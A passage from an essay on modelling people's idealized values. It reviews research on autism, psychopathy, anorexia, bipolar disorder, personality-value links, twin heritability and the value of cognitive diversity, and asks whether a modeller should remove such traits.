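Part of the case for accommodation depends on the empirical claim that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued for this claim in *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (2012) and called the mutual difficulty the double empathy problem. He also argued that observers blame the autistic person for it because non-autistic people are the majority.

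The idea can be tested by comparing how well different pairs of people communicate. If autistic people simply communicate badly, two autistic people should do worst, and a mixed pair should fall in between. If the trouble is a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people, the mixed pair should do worst, and two autistic people should do as well as two non-autistic people.

Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested Milton's idea in *Autistic Peer-to-Peer Information Transfer Is Highly Effective* (2020) with a version of the game of telephone. They arranged 72 adults in nine chains of eight, of which three were all autistic, three all non-autistic and three mixed. The first person in each chain heard a story, and each person retold it to the next. As Milton's idea predicts, the autistic chains preserved about as many details as the non-autistic ones, while the mixed chains lost details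 faster. People in mixed chains also reported less rapport.

But 72 people in nine chains provide much less evidence than 72 people tested separately. Suppose a story has 30 details and each person passes on 80% of what they hear. About five details survive eight tellings (30 × 0.8⁸). If the second person is distracted and passes on only 40%, everyone further down the chain hears half as many details. With three chains of each kind, one or two forgetful people could produce a difference between the groups.

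The larger study did not replicate the difference. In *Information Transfer Within and Between Autistic and Non-Autistic People* (2025), Crompton and colleagues tested 311 people, more than four times as many as in the earlier study. Autistic, non-autistic and mixed chains did not differ significantly in how much information they passed on. Autistic and non-autistic people still tended to prefer interacting with others in their own group.

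The 2025 result counts against both simple theories. Autistic people passed on information no worse than others did, and mixing the two groups did not make them worse at it. The remaining mismatch is in how people feel about each other. A 2017 study by Noah Sasson and colleagues also found that non-autistic observers formed worse first impressions of autistic people when they saw or heard them speak, but not when they read a transcript of the same words. The observers seem to have been reacting to the speakers' manner.

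Retelling a story is also easier than most social life, which can involve guessing whether a friend is offended or when to leave a party. Profoundly autistic people can't take part in such a study. The evidence supports a modest version of Milton's claim, limited to autistic people who speak fluently.

Suppose an autistic man named Daniel turns down most invitations. Someone building an idealized model of him might conclude that he doesn't value company. Or they might give the model better social skills, find that it accepts more invitations, and conclude that Daniel's social skills were the problem. Both conclusions would be wrong if Daniel likes company but dislikes how people react to him. He would then accept more invitations if his hosts reacted differently, even if he didn't change.

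### Yudkowsky's pill

If experts disagree about what counts as a disorder, a modeller might let the people concerned decide. One way to ask them comes from Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), which says that a psychopath still shares a moral frame of reference with other people if the psychopath, fully informed, would decide to take a pill that made them a non-psychopath. Yudkowsky says he would take such a pill himself if he learned that brain damage had reduced his ability to care about others. CEV similarly extrapolates people as the people they wished they were.

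Yudkowsky uses the pill to decide whether two people are really disagreeing about morality or just want different things. He admits that some psychopaths might refuse it. A modeller could use the test more ambitiously, to remove the traits whose bearers would take the pill and keep the rest.

The psychopath could be fully informed and still not know whether to take the pill, because he must also decide which satisfactions to count. Suppose he now gets 10 units of satisfaction from exploiting people. After the pill, he would get 2 from what remains of his old pleasures and 12 from love and friendship. If he counts everything his future self will enjoy, the pill would give him 14 and he should take it, but if he counts only what he cares about now, it would give him 2 and he should refuse.

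Readers of the 2008 post asked about the reverse of Yudkowsky's pill, one that would turn ordinary people into psychopaths. One wondered about people who would choose to take it, and another guessed that plenty would if there were no social consequences. A third, who said his highest goal was his own happiness, found the question difficult. He decided that as a psychopath he would be someone else, and he was not sure he cared whether that person was happy. A psychopath could refuse Yudkowsky's pill for the same reason.

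Another reader asked whether Yudkowsky would tell a gay man that, if fully informed, he would take a pill to change his orientation. Some gay men in the 1950s would have taken it because they had learned to think of themselves as ill or wanted to stay out of prison. Their willingness would have been better evidence of how gay men were treated in the 1950s than of what was good for them. The answer can also depend on how the trait is described. Yudkowsky imagines hearing that his ability to care is "damaged", and most people would want to repair damage. Ruth might accept a pill for an "overactive fear response" but refuse one that would "make you less careful".

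### What people say about a cure

Real surveys have these problems and others. Steven Kapp and colleagues, in *Deficit, Difference, or Both?* (2013), surveyed 657 people online, including autistic people, their relatives and friends, and people with no particular connection to autism. Those who identified as autistic, and those who had heard of neurodiversity, were more likely to see autism as a positive identity that needs no cure. The groups also agreed on a lot, and many people saw autism as both a difference and a source of difficulty.

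People chose whether to answer this survey, which can greatly change the result. Suppose 30% of autistic adults would take a cure, but those who wouldn't are three times as likely to answer because they spend more time in the online groups that share such surveys. Then only 12.5% of autistic respondents would take a cure (0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3)).

An online survey also misses people who cannot fill it in. Suppose a fair survey found that 15% of the autistic people able to answer it would take a cure. If 26.7% of all autistic people could not answer it, the true share could be anywhere from 11% to 38%, assuming everyone has a view. Chapman acknowledged in 2021 that there were no data on how people considered severely disabled view these questions. Some non-speaking autistic writers support the neurodiversity movement, but people who write and publish are not typical of any group.

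People with bipolar disorder have periods of depression and of mania, which is unusually high energy and mood. In a 2006 television documentary, the actor Stephen Fry asked people with the condition whether they would press a button to take it away, and most would not. The programme had chosen people who were willing to discuss their illness on television, which probably excluded many whose lives the illness had ruined. The psychiatrist Gordon Parker and colleagues later studied the same "magic button" question in people with mood disorders, and some of them would also have kept their condition.

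In an earlier study, *Clouds and Silver Linings* (1980), Kay Redfield Jamison and colleagues questioned 35 patients with bipolar disorder and 26 with depression alone. Many of the bipolar patients credited their illness with lasting benefits such as greater sensitivity and creativity. All were clinic patients ill enough to need treatment, so the sample left out people who avoided doctors or had died. The benefits were also self-reported, and mania is known for making people overrate their own work.

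Jamison, a psychologist who has bipolar disorder, wrote in her memoir, *An Unquiet Mind* (1995), that she would not choose to have the illness if she couldn't take lithium, which controls it, but thinks she would choose it if she could. A survey that offered her only "cure" or "no cure" would have recorded a preference for the illness, but not that her preference depended on treatment. A modeller should therefore ask about at least three versions of a person: one without the condition, one with it untreated, and one with it treated.

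Chapman suggests the term "neurotype dysphoria" for people whose goals or sense of identity clash with the kind of mind they have. Chapman leaves it to them whether to change their self-image or, if a treatment existed, the kind of mind they have. But Chapman firmly opposes research towards a cure for autism, partly because most autistic people see it as eugenics. This is a reasonable view about how to spend limited funds, but it means that, like Ruth under averaging, a minority of autistic people may never get what they want because the majority wants something else.

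### Thinness above life

Endorsement is least convincing in anorexia nervosa, in which people starve themselves, sometimes to death. Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and colleagues interviewed ten patients aged 13 to 21 and gave them a standard test of competence to make decisions about treatment. *Competence to Make Treatment Decisions in Anorexia Nervosa* (2006) reports that the patients generally did well. They understood their illness, knew that it could kill them and could reason about the options. But some of them cared more about being thin than about staying alive, including one who did not particularly want to die.

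The interviewers also asked a version of the pill question. When they asked one patient to imagine that someone could make her anorexia disappear with a magic wand, she said she couldn't accept, because it had become part of who she was.

The patients already knew the relevant facts, so full information would not change these answers. A modeller who accepted whatever values people endorse would have to record that these patients valued thinness above life. Tan and colleagues suggest that such values may come from the disorder, and that this may make a patient less competent to refuse treatment even if her reasoning is sound.

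Most people will agree that a doctor may set aside the value an anorexia patient places on thinness because it comes from her disorder, but this is risky as a general rule. It depends on having identified the disorder correctly, and psychiatrists in 1970, who classed homosexuality as a disorder, could have used it against gay people. Ranking thinness above life is not enough to identify a disorder, because a hunger striker also ranks something above life. One difference is that a hunger striker usually has a goal that would still make sense to them if they were well fed. In anorexia, starvation itself changes how people think about food, so the illness helps to sustain the value that keeps the patient from treating it.

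Patients can also support being treated against their will. In a later study, published in 2010, Tan and colleagues interviewed 29 young women who had anorexia or had recovered from it. The women broadly agreed that compulsory treatment was right when it was necessary to save a life. A patient who is refusing food may therefore hold a general view that would permit feeding her to save her life.

### When the trait shapes the judge

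Suppose a modeller asks Ruth, who is anxious, whether she would like to be calmer. She imagines missing some danger and says no. The modeller then simulates a calmer Ruth and asks whether she would like to be anxious again. She remembers all the evenings she spent worrying and also says no. Whether Ruth wants to be anxious can therefore depend on whether the modeller asks before or after the change, because her anxiety or its absence affects how she answers.

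Gratitude after treatment is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. A woman who has recovered from anorexia is usually glad that somebody treated her, but a person turned into a psychopath by a pill might also be glad, and would have no regrets about the people he used to love.

A modeller can still learn something by asking both the anxious Ruth and the calm Ruth. If they agree on whether to remove the anxiety, the modeller can do as they wish without deciding which of them is the better judge. If they disagree, their answers don't settle the question, but they may still share other goals. If both want to visit their sister, and the anxious Ruth cannot get on a train, then her anxiety is preventing something they both want. The anorexia patient who does not really want to die is in a similar position.

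People whose condition comes and goes can compare life with and without it from experience. Some people with bipolar disorder write instructions while they are well, asking doctors to treat them during their next manic episode even if they refuse at the time. This is good evidence of what they want, because they have been manic before and know what they would be giving up. But the instructions put what the person wants while well ahead of what they want while manic. Someone in the middle of a mania might gladly write instructions forbidding treatment during the dull months that follow.

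People's endorsement of their own traits also cannot settle cases in which a trait mainly harms others. A psychopath's contentment with himself gives his victims no reason to accept how he treats them, so a modeller must consider their interests separately.

If the anxious Ruth and the calm Ruth disagree about removing her anxiety, and no goal they share settles the question, the modeller should leave the anxiety in the model. He can then keep asking her about it and still remove it later. If he removes it now, he can consult only the calm Ruth, who will approve of the removal.

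## Do differences in temperament and condition change what people value?

Anxiety might make Ruth behave cautiously without making her care more about safety than other people do. If so, removing the anxiety from a model of her would change how it behaves but preserve her values. Psychologists can test part of this by measuring people's traits and values separately and checking whether they are correlated.

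A trait describes how someone tends to think, feel and act, while a value is a goal that someone considers important. Someone can value creativity without being creative. The most widely used list of values, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, has ten, including power, stimulation, self-direction, tradition, security and benevolence (concern for the people close to you).

### Personality and basic values

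*Personality Traits and Personal Values* (Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi, 2015) combined 60 studies that compared the Big Five with Schwartz's values in about 55,000 people. The largest correlation, 0.45, was between agreeableness and benevolence. The correlation between openness and self-direction was 0.37. Correcting for the imprecision of the questionnaires raised these figures to 0.61 and 0.52.

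Agreeableness therefore shares 20% (0.45²) of its variation with benevolence using the raw correlation, or 37% (0.61²) using the corrected one. If both traits are normally distributed, someone more agreeable than average has a 65–71% chance of valuing benevolence more than average.

Suppose agreeableness causes people to value benevolence, and a modeller gives everyone average agreeableness. The standard deviation of benevolence falls by only 11–21%, but the effect is larger at the extremes. The share of people at least two of the original standard deviations above average falls from 2.3% to between 0.6% and 1.3%, so the model loses roughly half to three-quarters of the people who most value helping those close to them. If benevolence instead makes people agreeable, because someone who values helping gets into the habit of it, changing the trait might not change the value. We can't tell from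 correlations which way the influence runs.

Neuroticism, by contrast, was almost unrelated to values. Parks-Leduc and colleagues measured its opposite, emotional stability, and found corrected correlations between −0.05 and 0.03 with all ten values. The largest accounts for a quarter of 1% of the differences between people in that value. The researchers had expected weak links because values are beliefs about what matters, while emotional stability mainly concerns feelings. Openness, the most intellectual of the five traits, had some of the strongest links to values.

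The questionnaires may partly explain some of the strong links. In one common questionnaire, people rate values directly. In another, they read a description of a person, such as a woman who looks for adventures, and say how similar they are to her, which comes close to describing their own personality. The corrected correlation between agreeableness and benevolence was 0.71 with the second questionnaire but 0.46 with the first. The link between openness and self-direction hardly changed. For emotional stability and stimulation, the two questionnaires gave correlations of −0.10 and 0.10, which nearly cancelled out in the average.

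The result for neuroticism suggests that anxious people rank their values much as calm people do, but it doesn't justify removing Ruth's anxiety from a model of her. An assistant acting for Ruth needs to know how much of one thing she would give up for another, and a ranking of broad goals doesn't show this. Schwartz's "security", for example, covers things like family safety, social order and cleanliness. Ruth and her neighbour may both call these very important and still disagree about whether to swap £4 for an even chance of £10.

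Some genetic evidence also connects neuroticism with values. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, scored people on the gene variants that make neuroticism more likely. Schwartz's model arranges values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. The associations between the genetic score and each value rose and fell in order around this circle, as expected if people with higher scores tend to favour the values on one side over those on the other. Such a pattern can be real but very weak. The same variants may also influence other traits, so they could affect values without making people more neurotic.

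### What twin studies say about values

Researchers use twin studies to test whether genetic differences contribute to differences in values. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the variants that differ between people, so a trait that genes influence should be more similar in identical twins. The simplest estimate of heritability is twice the difference between the trait's correlation in identical twins and its correlation in fraternal twins.

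*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) describes an earlier German twin study. After correction for measurement error, authoritarianism, here meaning a preference for order, convention and obedience, had a correlation of 0.88 in identical twins and 0.60 in fraternal twins. Doubling the difference between the two correlations gives a heritability of 56%. For social dominance, a preference for some groups ranking above others, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.62, which gives a heritability of only 8%.

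These simple estimates can be too low. People tend to choose partners with similar politics, so fraternal twins may inherit similar genetic variants from both parents and share more than half of the variants that influence political views. The formula then counts some of their genetic similarity as an effect of their shared home.

*Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values and found statistically significant heritability estimates between 24.5% and 85.7%. The environment family members share generally mattered less than genes. The heritability range leaves out the weakest results, which were not statistically significant.

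Moral views show a similar pattern. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*, reports Timothy Bates's study of 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia. The study measured impartial concern for everyone's wellbeing and willingness to harm some people for the greater good, two attitudes that people often group together as utilitarian. The first was 58% heritable and the second 42%, and the genetic influences on them were largely separate. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* similarly distinguishes people who care about justice on principle from people who care about it when it suits them.

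In an earlier study, the political scientist Kevin Smith and colleagues tested twins on "moral foundations", basic concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty and purity. They found little evidence that these were heritable or even stable over time, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Study shakes foundation of morals' role in political ideology*. In *Are moral foundations heritable?*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who helped develop the theory of moral foundations, objects that the first round used a very short, improvised questionnaire that hardly measured them at all. If twins answered at random, identical pairs would look no more alike than fraternal pairs, so a bad enough questionnaire can hide any genetic influence. In 2023 Michael Zakharin and Bates studied 2,020 twins and found substantial heritability for the broad groups of foundations, which supports Haidt's objection.

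Critics also doubt the twin method. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* points out that heritability estimates based on DNA are almost always lower than those from twins. For behavioural problems, the DNA estimate is 6% and the twin estimate is 58%. As with personality, rare variants may explain some of the gap. But twin studies can also exaggerate heritability, for example if parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones.

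Kandler and colleagues reduced some of these problems by including parents and other siblings in a study of 1,440 German families. Genes still mattered for both authoritarianism and social dominance. Parents also passed on authoritarianism through upbringing. About 17% of its variation came from an overlap between genes and upbringing, because the parents who passed on the genes also provided a home that pushed their children in the same direction. Early twin studies of personality had found no such influence of the home. According to *Missing compared to what?*, a review of research on heritability and culture, one study reported "no trace" of a shared environment.

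Kandler and colleagues expected genes to matter more as people grew up and chose their own surroundings, but they found no significant difference in genetic influence between twins aged about 15, 21 and 27. Experiences that only the twins shared had more effect on authoritarianism in the older groups, perhaps because twins influence each other. The questionnaires had only four items for each attitude, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

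### The dispute over shard theory

In 2022, Geoffrey Miller, the evolutionary psychologist who co-wrote the papers on personality genetics and mental disorders discussed earlier, used twin studies to criticize shard theory, a theory from AI alignment research. Shard theory holds that people learn their values as simple inherited reward systems reinforce what they do in particular situations. Miller argued that this view treats people as too similar at birth. If everyone starts with the same few crude rewards, upbringing and culture should explain most differences in values, but twin studies find that political, religious and moral values are all partly heritable.

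The theory's developers replied that they had never assumed the rewards were the same in everyone. They expected genes to account for about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. Simple rewards can produce complicated values, and small differences in those rewards can lead to different values. Heritability shows that genetic differences affect a trait, but not how.

Another AI researcher gave an example of how learned values could be heritable. Some people may have temperaments that make arguments for strict authority appealing. A child with this temperament who never hears such arguments at home will not be authoritarian, but may become so as an adult after hearing them elsewhere. Genes would have influenced the adult's politics even though every political belief was learned.

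Both sides of this dispute accept that inherited differences affect what people value. But if the developers are right about learning, the age at which a modeller removes a trait matters, because removing it from birth may also remove values it helped form. Suppose Ruth's anxiety kept her at home as a child, where she read constantly and came to love books. If the modeller removes her anxiety at 30, the modelled Ruth will still love books. If she is modelled as calm from birth, she may have spent her childhood climbing trees and care little about reading.

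Miller also suggested that each personality trait is built around values, and that neurotic people place more value on safety. The questionnaires do not directly support the claim about safety, since the corrected correlation between emotional stability and security was only −0.03. Charpentier's gambling experiment supports it better, because anxious people avoided uncertainty more than others did. Neurotic people may give up more for safety in particular choices without ranking it higher as a principle.

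### Dean's argument for several moral types

If temperament affects values, evolution may have preserved moral disagreement along with differences in temperament. Dean (2012) argues in *Evolution and Moral Diversity* that evolution preserved both, because no single kind of mind succeeds in every social setting.

Dean begins with politics, where people who score high on openness tend to be liberal in the American sense and conscientious people tend to be conservative. He thinks temperament influences political attitudes by shaping how people see the world. Someone with a strong fear response experiences the same street as more dangerous than others do, so policies that promise security appeal to them more. In one experiment, liberals and conservatives both moved towards conservative attitudes when they judged an imaginary society that was clearly dangerous. When the evidence about danger was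 ambiguous, their usual differences returned.

A mind that could adapt perfectly to any social setting would need time and energy to read each one, and other people would send it false signals. Dean thinks evolution therefore gave people some flexibility but also different starting points, and that frequency-dependent selection preserves all the types.

He supports this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or cheat. Suppose both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they cheat, but if only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Trusting players always cooperate, while wary players cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's previous move.

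Over ten rounds, a cheat gets 50 points from a trusting partner but only 14 from a wary one. Trusting and wary players get 30 from each other. A lone cheat therefore does better than everyone else only if more than 44% of the others are trusting. Wary players protect the trusting ones, who would otherwise attract cheats. Dean cites simulations that produced a similar arrangement, a core of very cooperative strategies surrounded by a "shield" of suspicious ones.

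The evidence for these steps is uneven. Many studies connect personality with politics, and twin studies show that both are partly heritable. When Dean wrote, he had little direct evidence that personality affects moral judgment, and he said that psychologists still had to test this. The links Parks-Leduc and colleagues found between traits and values now partly fill this gap, as does the heritability of moral attitudes.

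The evolutionary step in the argument remains the weakest. A strategy in a computer game is not a temperament, since one person can be trusting with friends and wary with strangers. Dean uses extraversion as an example of frequency-dependent selection, citing Nettle's finding that extraverts have more sexual partners but more accidents. This finding shows a trade-off, but not that extraverts do better when they are rare. Even if selection did preserve several moral types, cheats might be one of them, as in Mealey's account of psychopathy.

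If a fearful temperament changes how dangerous the world looks, people may still disagree about policing or punishment after reading the same statistics, because statistics rarely settle how much danger is too much. This is a problem for modellers whether or not Dean's evolutionary account is correct.

### Refusing money from a bad cause

Studies of psychiatric and neurodevelopmental conditions test larger differences than those between ordinary personalities. In a 2021 brain-imaging experiment, *Right Temporoparietal Junction Underlies Avoidance of Moral Transgression in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Yang Hu and colleagues gave autistic and non-autistic participants two kinds of offer. Participants could give up their own money to help a good cause, or gain money by letting a bad cause benefit too. They made some choices in private and others in front of an observer.

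Autistic participants refused to profit from the bad cause much more often than the others. Hu and colleagues fitted a model to the choices and concluded that autistic participants treated both the tainted money and the benefit to the bad cause as stronger reasons to refuse. The researchers described the autistic group as more inflexible in following a moral rule, even when breaking it would benefit them.

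The same choices could equally well be interpreted as resistance to bribery. Suppose Daniel, the autistic man who turns down most invitations, refuses £10 because accepting it would send money to an organization he thinks is cruel. A modeller who takes the non-autistic group as the standard would treat his refusal as an error and correct the model so that he accepts the money, while one who takes Daniel as the standard would conclude that the others gave in to temptation. Like the gambling experiments, this one measured a difference between the groups but did not show which group, if either, was making a mistake.

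"Inflexible" could still describe Daniel accurately, and a further experiment could test this. Suppose accepting an offer would give the bad cause £1 and Daniel £100, which he could give to a charity that would undo the harm many times over. If he refuses automatically and later wishes he had accepted, his rule is keeping him from something he wants. If he understands the calculation and still refuses to have any part in the cruelty, he holds a view that many moral philosophers defend. The modeller should also ask people who took the money in the original experiment whether they stand by their choice, since some may regret it.

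The experiment was small, and everyone in it could follow a fairly complicated task inside a scanner, so it provides little evidence about autistic people with severe intellectual disabilities. It also can't establish that autism made the participants principled, because people who are often treated unfairly might come to dislike unfairness more, whether or not they are autistic.

### Do psychopaths judge differently?

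In 2018 Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined 23 studies of 4,376 people and found that psychopathy, the condition we would most expect to change moral values, was linked to only small differences. More psychopathic people were somewhat more willing to accept harm for a greater good in moral dilemmas, with a correlation of about 0.16, or roughly 2.6% of the differences between people. The correlation with poorer moral reasoning was about 0.10, or roughly 1%.

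Suppose half of all people would sacrifice one person to save five. A correlation of 0.16 would mean that about 58% of the more psychopathic half would make that choice, as would about 42% of the less psychopathic half. Most of these studies measured psychopathic traits on a scale, so they can't rule out a larger difference in the most extreme cases.

Dilemmas like this are also a poor measure of what psychopaths care about, because they offer only two answers, "sacrifice" and "refuse". One person may sacrifice the victim out of concern for the other five, and another because the victim's death doesn't bother him, yet both get the same score. The researchers who designed the utilitarianism questionnaire that Bates used found that willingness to harm goes with psychopathic traits, while impartial concern goes with empathy.

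Psychopaths may also know what other people consider wrong and not care. Maaike Cima and colleagues concluded this in 2010 after finding that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. A modeller who asked people what is right would therefore find psychopaths almost normal, but would find them very different after looking at how they treat others. Their behaviour matters more for an AI that is supposed to act on what people want, because someone can answer a moral questionnaire correctly and still want to exploit his friends.

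### A drug that changes moral judgments

Comparisons between groups leave open other explanations, such as upbringing or income. Drug experiments avoid this by altering a person's brain chemistry and observing how their judgments change. In *Serotonin Selectively Influences Moral Judgment and Behavior Through Effects on Harm Aversion* (2010), Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of the brain chemical serotonin. On other days the same volunteers took a placebo or a different drug.

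After taking citalopram, people were more likely to say it was wrong to harm one person to save several, but only when the harm was vivid and personal, such as pushing someone to his death. They also became more willing to accept unfair offers in a bargaining game in which rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. Crockett and colleagues attribute both results to a stronger dislike of hurting others. The effects were larger in people with more empathy.

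In a larger experiment in 2015, Crockett and colleagues measured this dislike by letting people pay to reduce the number of painful electric shocks that they or a stranger would receive. On a placebo, people paid about 35p per shock to spare themselves and 44p to spare the stranger. On citalopram, they paid about 60p and 73p. The drug raised the amount people paid to prevent pain, but in both conditions they paid roughly a quarter more to protect the stranger. A model that recorded only whether people care more about a stranger's pain than their own would not capture this change.

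Doctors commonly prescribe citalopram and similar drugs for anxiety. If Ruth took one, it might change her views about harming people as well as about gambling. The experiments don't prove this, because they tested single doses in healthy people, while patients take the drugs for months and their brains adapt. But given the results, a modeller can't safely assume that treating her anxiety would change nothing else.

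Someone who takes citalopram learns no new facts about the dilemma, and the experiments don't show whether her judgment is better with the drug or without it. Some patients say that they feel like themselves only when they take their medication, which makes it harder to argue that the placebo judgment is the real one because the drug is artificial.

### Do the differences survive reflection?

Theories that expect idealized people to agree assume that differences in values that come from temperament disappear when people think hard enough. If they did, temperament would matter less to an idealized model. Philosophers are a natural group to test this on, because they spend years thinking about questions that most people answer quickly.

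In *Do Judgments About Freedom and Responsibility Depend on Who You Are?* (2009), Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely asked people about a world in which earlier events completely determine everything that anyone does. Extraverts were more likely than introverts to say that a person in such a world could still act freely and deserve blame, a view philosophers call compatibilism. Extraverts have no obvious reason to know more about determinism, so the result is hard to explain by a difference in knowledge.

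Feltz and Cokely then worked with Eric Schulz to test whether expertise removes the link between extraversion and judgments about free will, in *Persistent Bias in Expert Judgments About Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (2011). They measured expertise with a test of knowledge about the free will debate. Extraversion still predicted the judgments of people who scored well. In 2019 Feltz and Cokely combined ten years of research on the question and still found a link.

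The effect is modest. A correlation of 0.2, for example, would leave 96% of the variance in people's judgments unexplained. CEV also requires much more than knowing the arguments about free will.

In a broader study, *The Psychology of Philosophy* (2021), David Yaden and Derek Anderson asked 314 professional philosophers about 30 philosophical questions and measured their personalities. They found little or no evidence that personality predicted the philosophers' views. But philosophers with lower wellbeing or more mental illness were more likely to believe that people lack free will because everything they do is determined.

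With 314 people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.16 at the usual threshold. Yaden and Anderson used a much stricter threshold because they tested many links at once, so they could easily have missed effects as small as those of extraversion. The link with mental illness passed the stricter test, but the causation could run in either direction. Depression may make people feel they have no control over their lives, or believing that nobody has free will may be depressing.

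None of these studies followed the same people as they learned. Experts with different temperaments might disagree more or less than they did as beginners, and we can't learn which from a single survey. A better test would measure extraversion and views on free will at the start of a long course, at the end, and a year later. If the gap between extraverts' and introverts' views shrank each time, we would have some reason to expect idealized people to agree. Researchers could test Ruth's caution the same way, by teaching anxious and calm people about risk and checking whether their choices between a sure £4 and a gamble became more alike.

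## What does a population gain or lose when its members become more alike?

A modeller who calms Ruth may also change what her neighbours would end up wanting, because people learn from those who live differently. John Stuart Mill made the classic case for such differences in the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He thought nobody could know in advance which ways of life were good, so societies needed "experiments in living", in which some people live unusually at their own risk and others see how it turns out. *Great minds think different* (Anomaly, Gyngell and Savulescu, 2019) applies his argument to psychological traits. It quotes his remark that unoriginal people are the least aware of needing originality in others, although somebody had to be the first to do everything they now take for granted.

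Mill also thought that unusual people needed room for their own sake, as different plants need different climates. He believed that people with strong desires behave badly because their consciences are weak, so the remedy is to strengthen their consciences rather than weaken their desires.

Mill defended people's freedom to live as they choose, not the preservation of unusual temperaments. But free people will try few ways of living if they all want the same life, and a population of Ruth's bolder neighbours might never find out how a very cautious life goes. Mill also allowed society to stop people from harming others, so his argument does not protect a psychopath who exploits his friends.

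### Do different thinkers beat better ones?

*Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) contains the best-known formal argument for variety. Hong and Page found that a randomly chosen team could beat a team of the best individuals, because those individuals tend to think alike.

Suppose there are four possible designs for a bridge, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ann can turn a 1 or a 2 into a 4, but she sees nothing wrong with a 3. Ben turns a 1 into a 2 and a 3 into a 4, but he can't improve a 2. If each starts from a design picked at random, Ann reaches 3.75 on average and Ben reaches 3. Two people who think exactly like Ann still average only 3.75, but Ann and Ben together always reach 4.

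Hong and Page's theorem generalizes this. It assumes that nobody can find the best solution from every starting point, but that whenever one person is stuck short of it, someone else can make an improvement. It also assumes that nobody makes a solution worse, that one person is better on average than each of the others, and that a second copy of that person adds nothing.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objects in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem then follows almost immediately. She illustrates this with six problem-solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick each solver at least once, and the six together always succeed. Ten thousand throws will produce more than fifty copies of the best solver, so the "best fifty" are all the same person, who sometimes fails. An employer can't hire fifty copies of one applicant, and fifty real people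 would divide the work. Thompson also found a counterexample to the theorem as Hong and Page stated it, though assuming that no two solutions are equally good would have ruled it out. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) changes the assumptions to make the comparison fairer and derives the opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation that doesn't depend on copies. They gave each of the numbers from 1 to 2,000 a random value and had solvers search for the highest. Each solver had three step lengths between 1 and 20 and moved forward by one of them whenever that led to a higher value. A group of ten random solvers did better than a group of the ten best. Thompson got the same result and listed the ten best solvers from one run. Three of them used the same steps, 6, 10 and 17, in different orders, so they tended to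 get stuck in the same places.

Thompson argues that if variety explained the random team's success, the most varied team should do best. She built teams with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, and they did worse than a typical random team. But the measure is crude because it counts the step sequences 6, 10, 17 and 10, 17, 6 as completely different. Her result may therefore be evidence against the measure more than against variety.

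Later simulations have narrowed the claim. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that random teams are more varied than expert teams when a problem has many tempting but inferior solutions and there are many ways to search. On simpler problems, the experts' shared method may be the right one. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) argue that the task in Hong and Page's model is too simple to show how diversity trades off against ability, and build a new version of the model to explore that trade-off.

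*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that the answer depends on the task. Earlier research found that ability matters more for hard technical problems and diversity matters more when people estimate a quantity. Suppose a river is going to rise by 5 metres. Ruth expects 7 and her neighbour expects 4, so their average is 5.5, which is closer than either guess. If a modeller calmed Ruth until she expected 4, the average would be off by 1 metre instead of half a metre. Ruth's pessimism improves the average only because it offsets her neighbour's optimism, and if her neighbour had correctly guessed 5, including her guess would make the average worse.

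All these results assume that everyone agrees on what counts as a better answer. Ann and Ben rank the four bridges in the same order, and Ruth and her neighbour both want to know how high the river will rise. Hong and Page's theorem therefore doesn't support the idea that a population benefits when its members want different things. *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* (2025) comes closer to supporting it by modelling scientists who judge theories by different standards. Under certain conditions, these scientists reach more satisfying results than scientists who share one standard, but scientific standards are much narrower than the values people live by.

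### Sticking with an unpopular idea

Disagreement can help a community even when one side is right from the start. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists choosing between two methods, one of them slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever method looks better so far and learns from colleagues' results. A run of unlucky results can lead all of them to abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

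Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. Some nineteenth-century doctors suspected that bacteria caused them. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria, and most researchers dropped the idea. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the early 1980s.

This can easily happen. Suppose the standard treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 55%. In a trial with 20 patients, the new treatment has a 25% chance of curing fewer than half of them. If everyone then gives up on it, the mistake is permanent. If one stubborn researcher goes on until she has treated 400 patients, the chance that the new treatment still looks worse than the old one falls to about 2%.

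In Zollman's model, the community does better if scientists start with strong convictions or if they see fewer of each other's results. It does worse when both are true, because the scientists then disagree for too long. A community therefore needs some people to hold out against the evidence for a while but eventually give in.

Unusual temperaments are only one way to get this delay. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (2023) argues that many arrangements improve group decisions by keeping several solutions under consideration for longer, though they usually slow the decision. Some of these depend on individual psychology, such as a reluctance to change course, and others depend on who talks to whom. A modeller who made everyone equally open-minded could compensate by dividing the simulated people into groups that rarely communicated,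 but only if he knew that the variation he had removed was useful.

### Improving people one at a time

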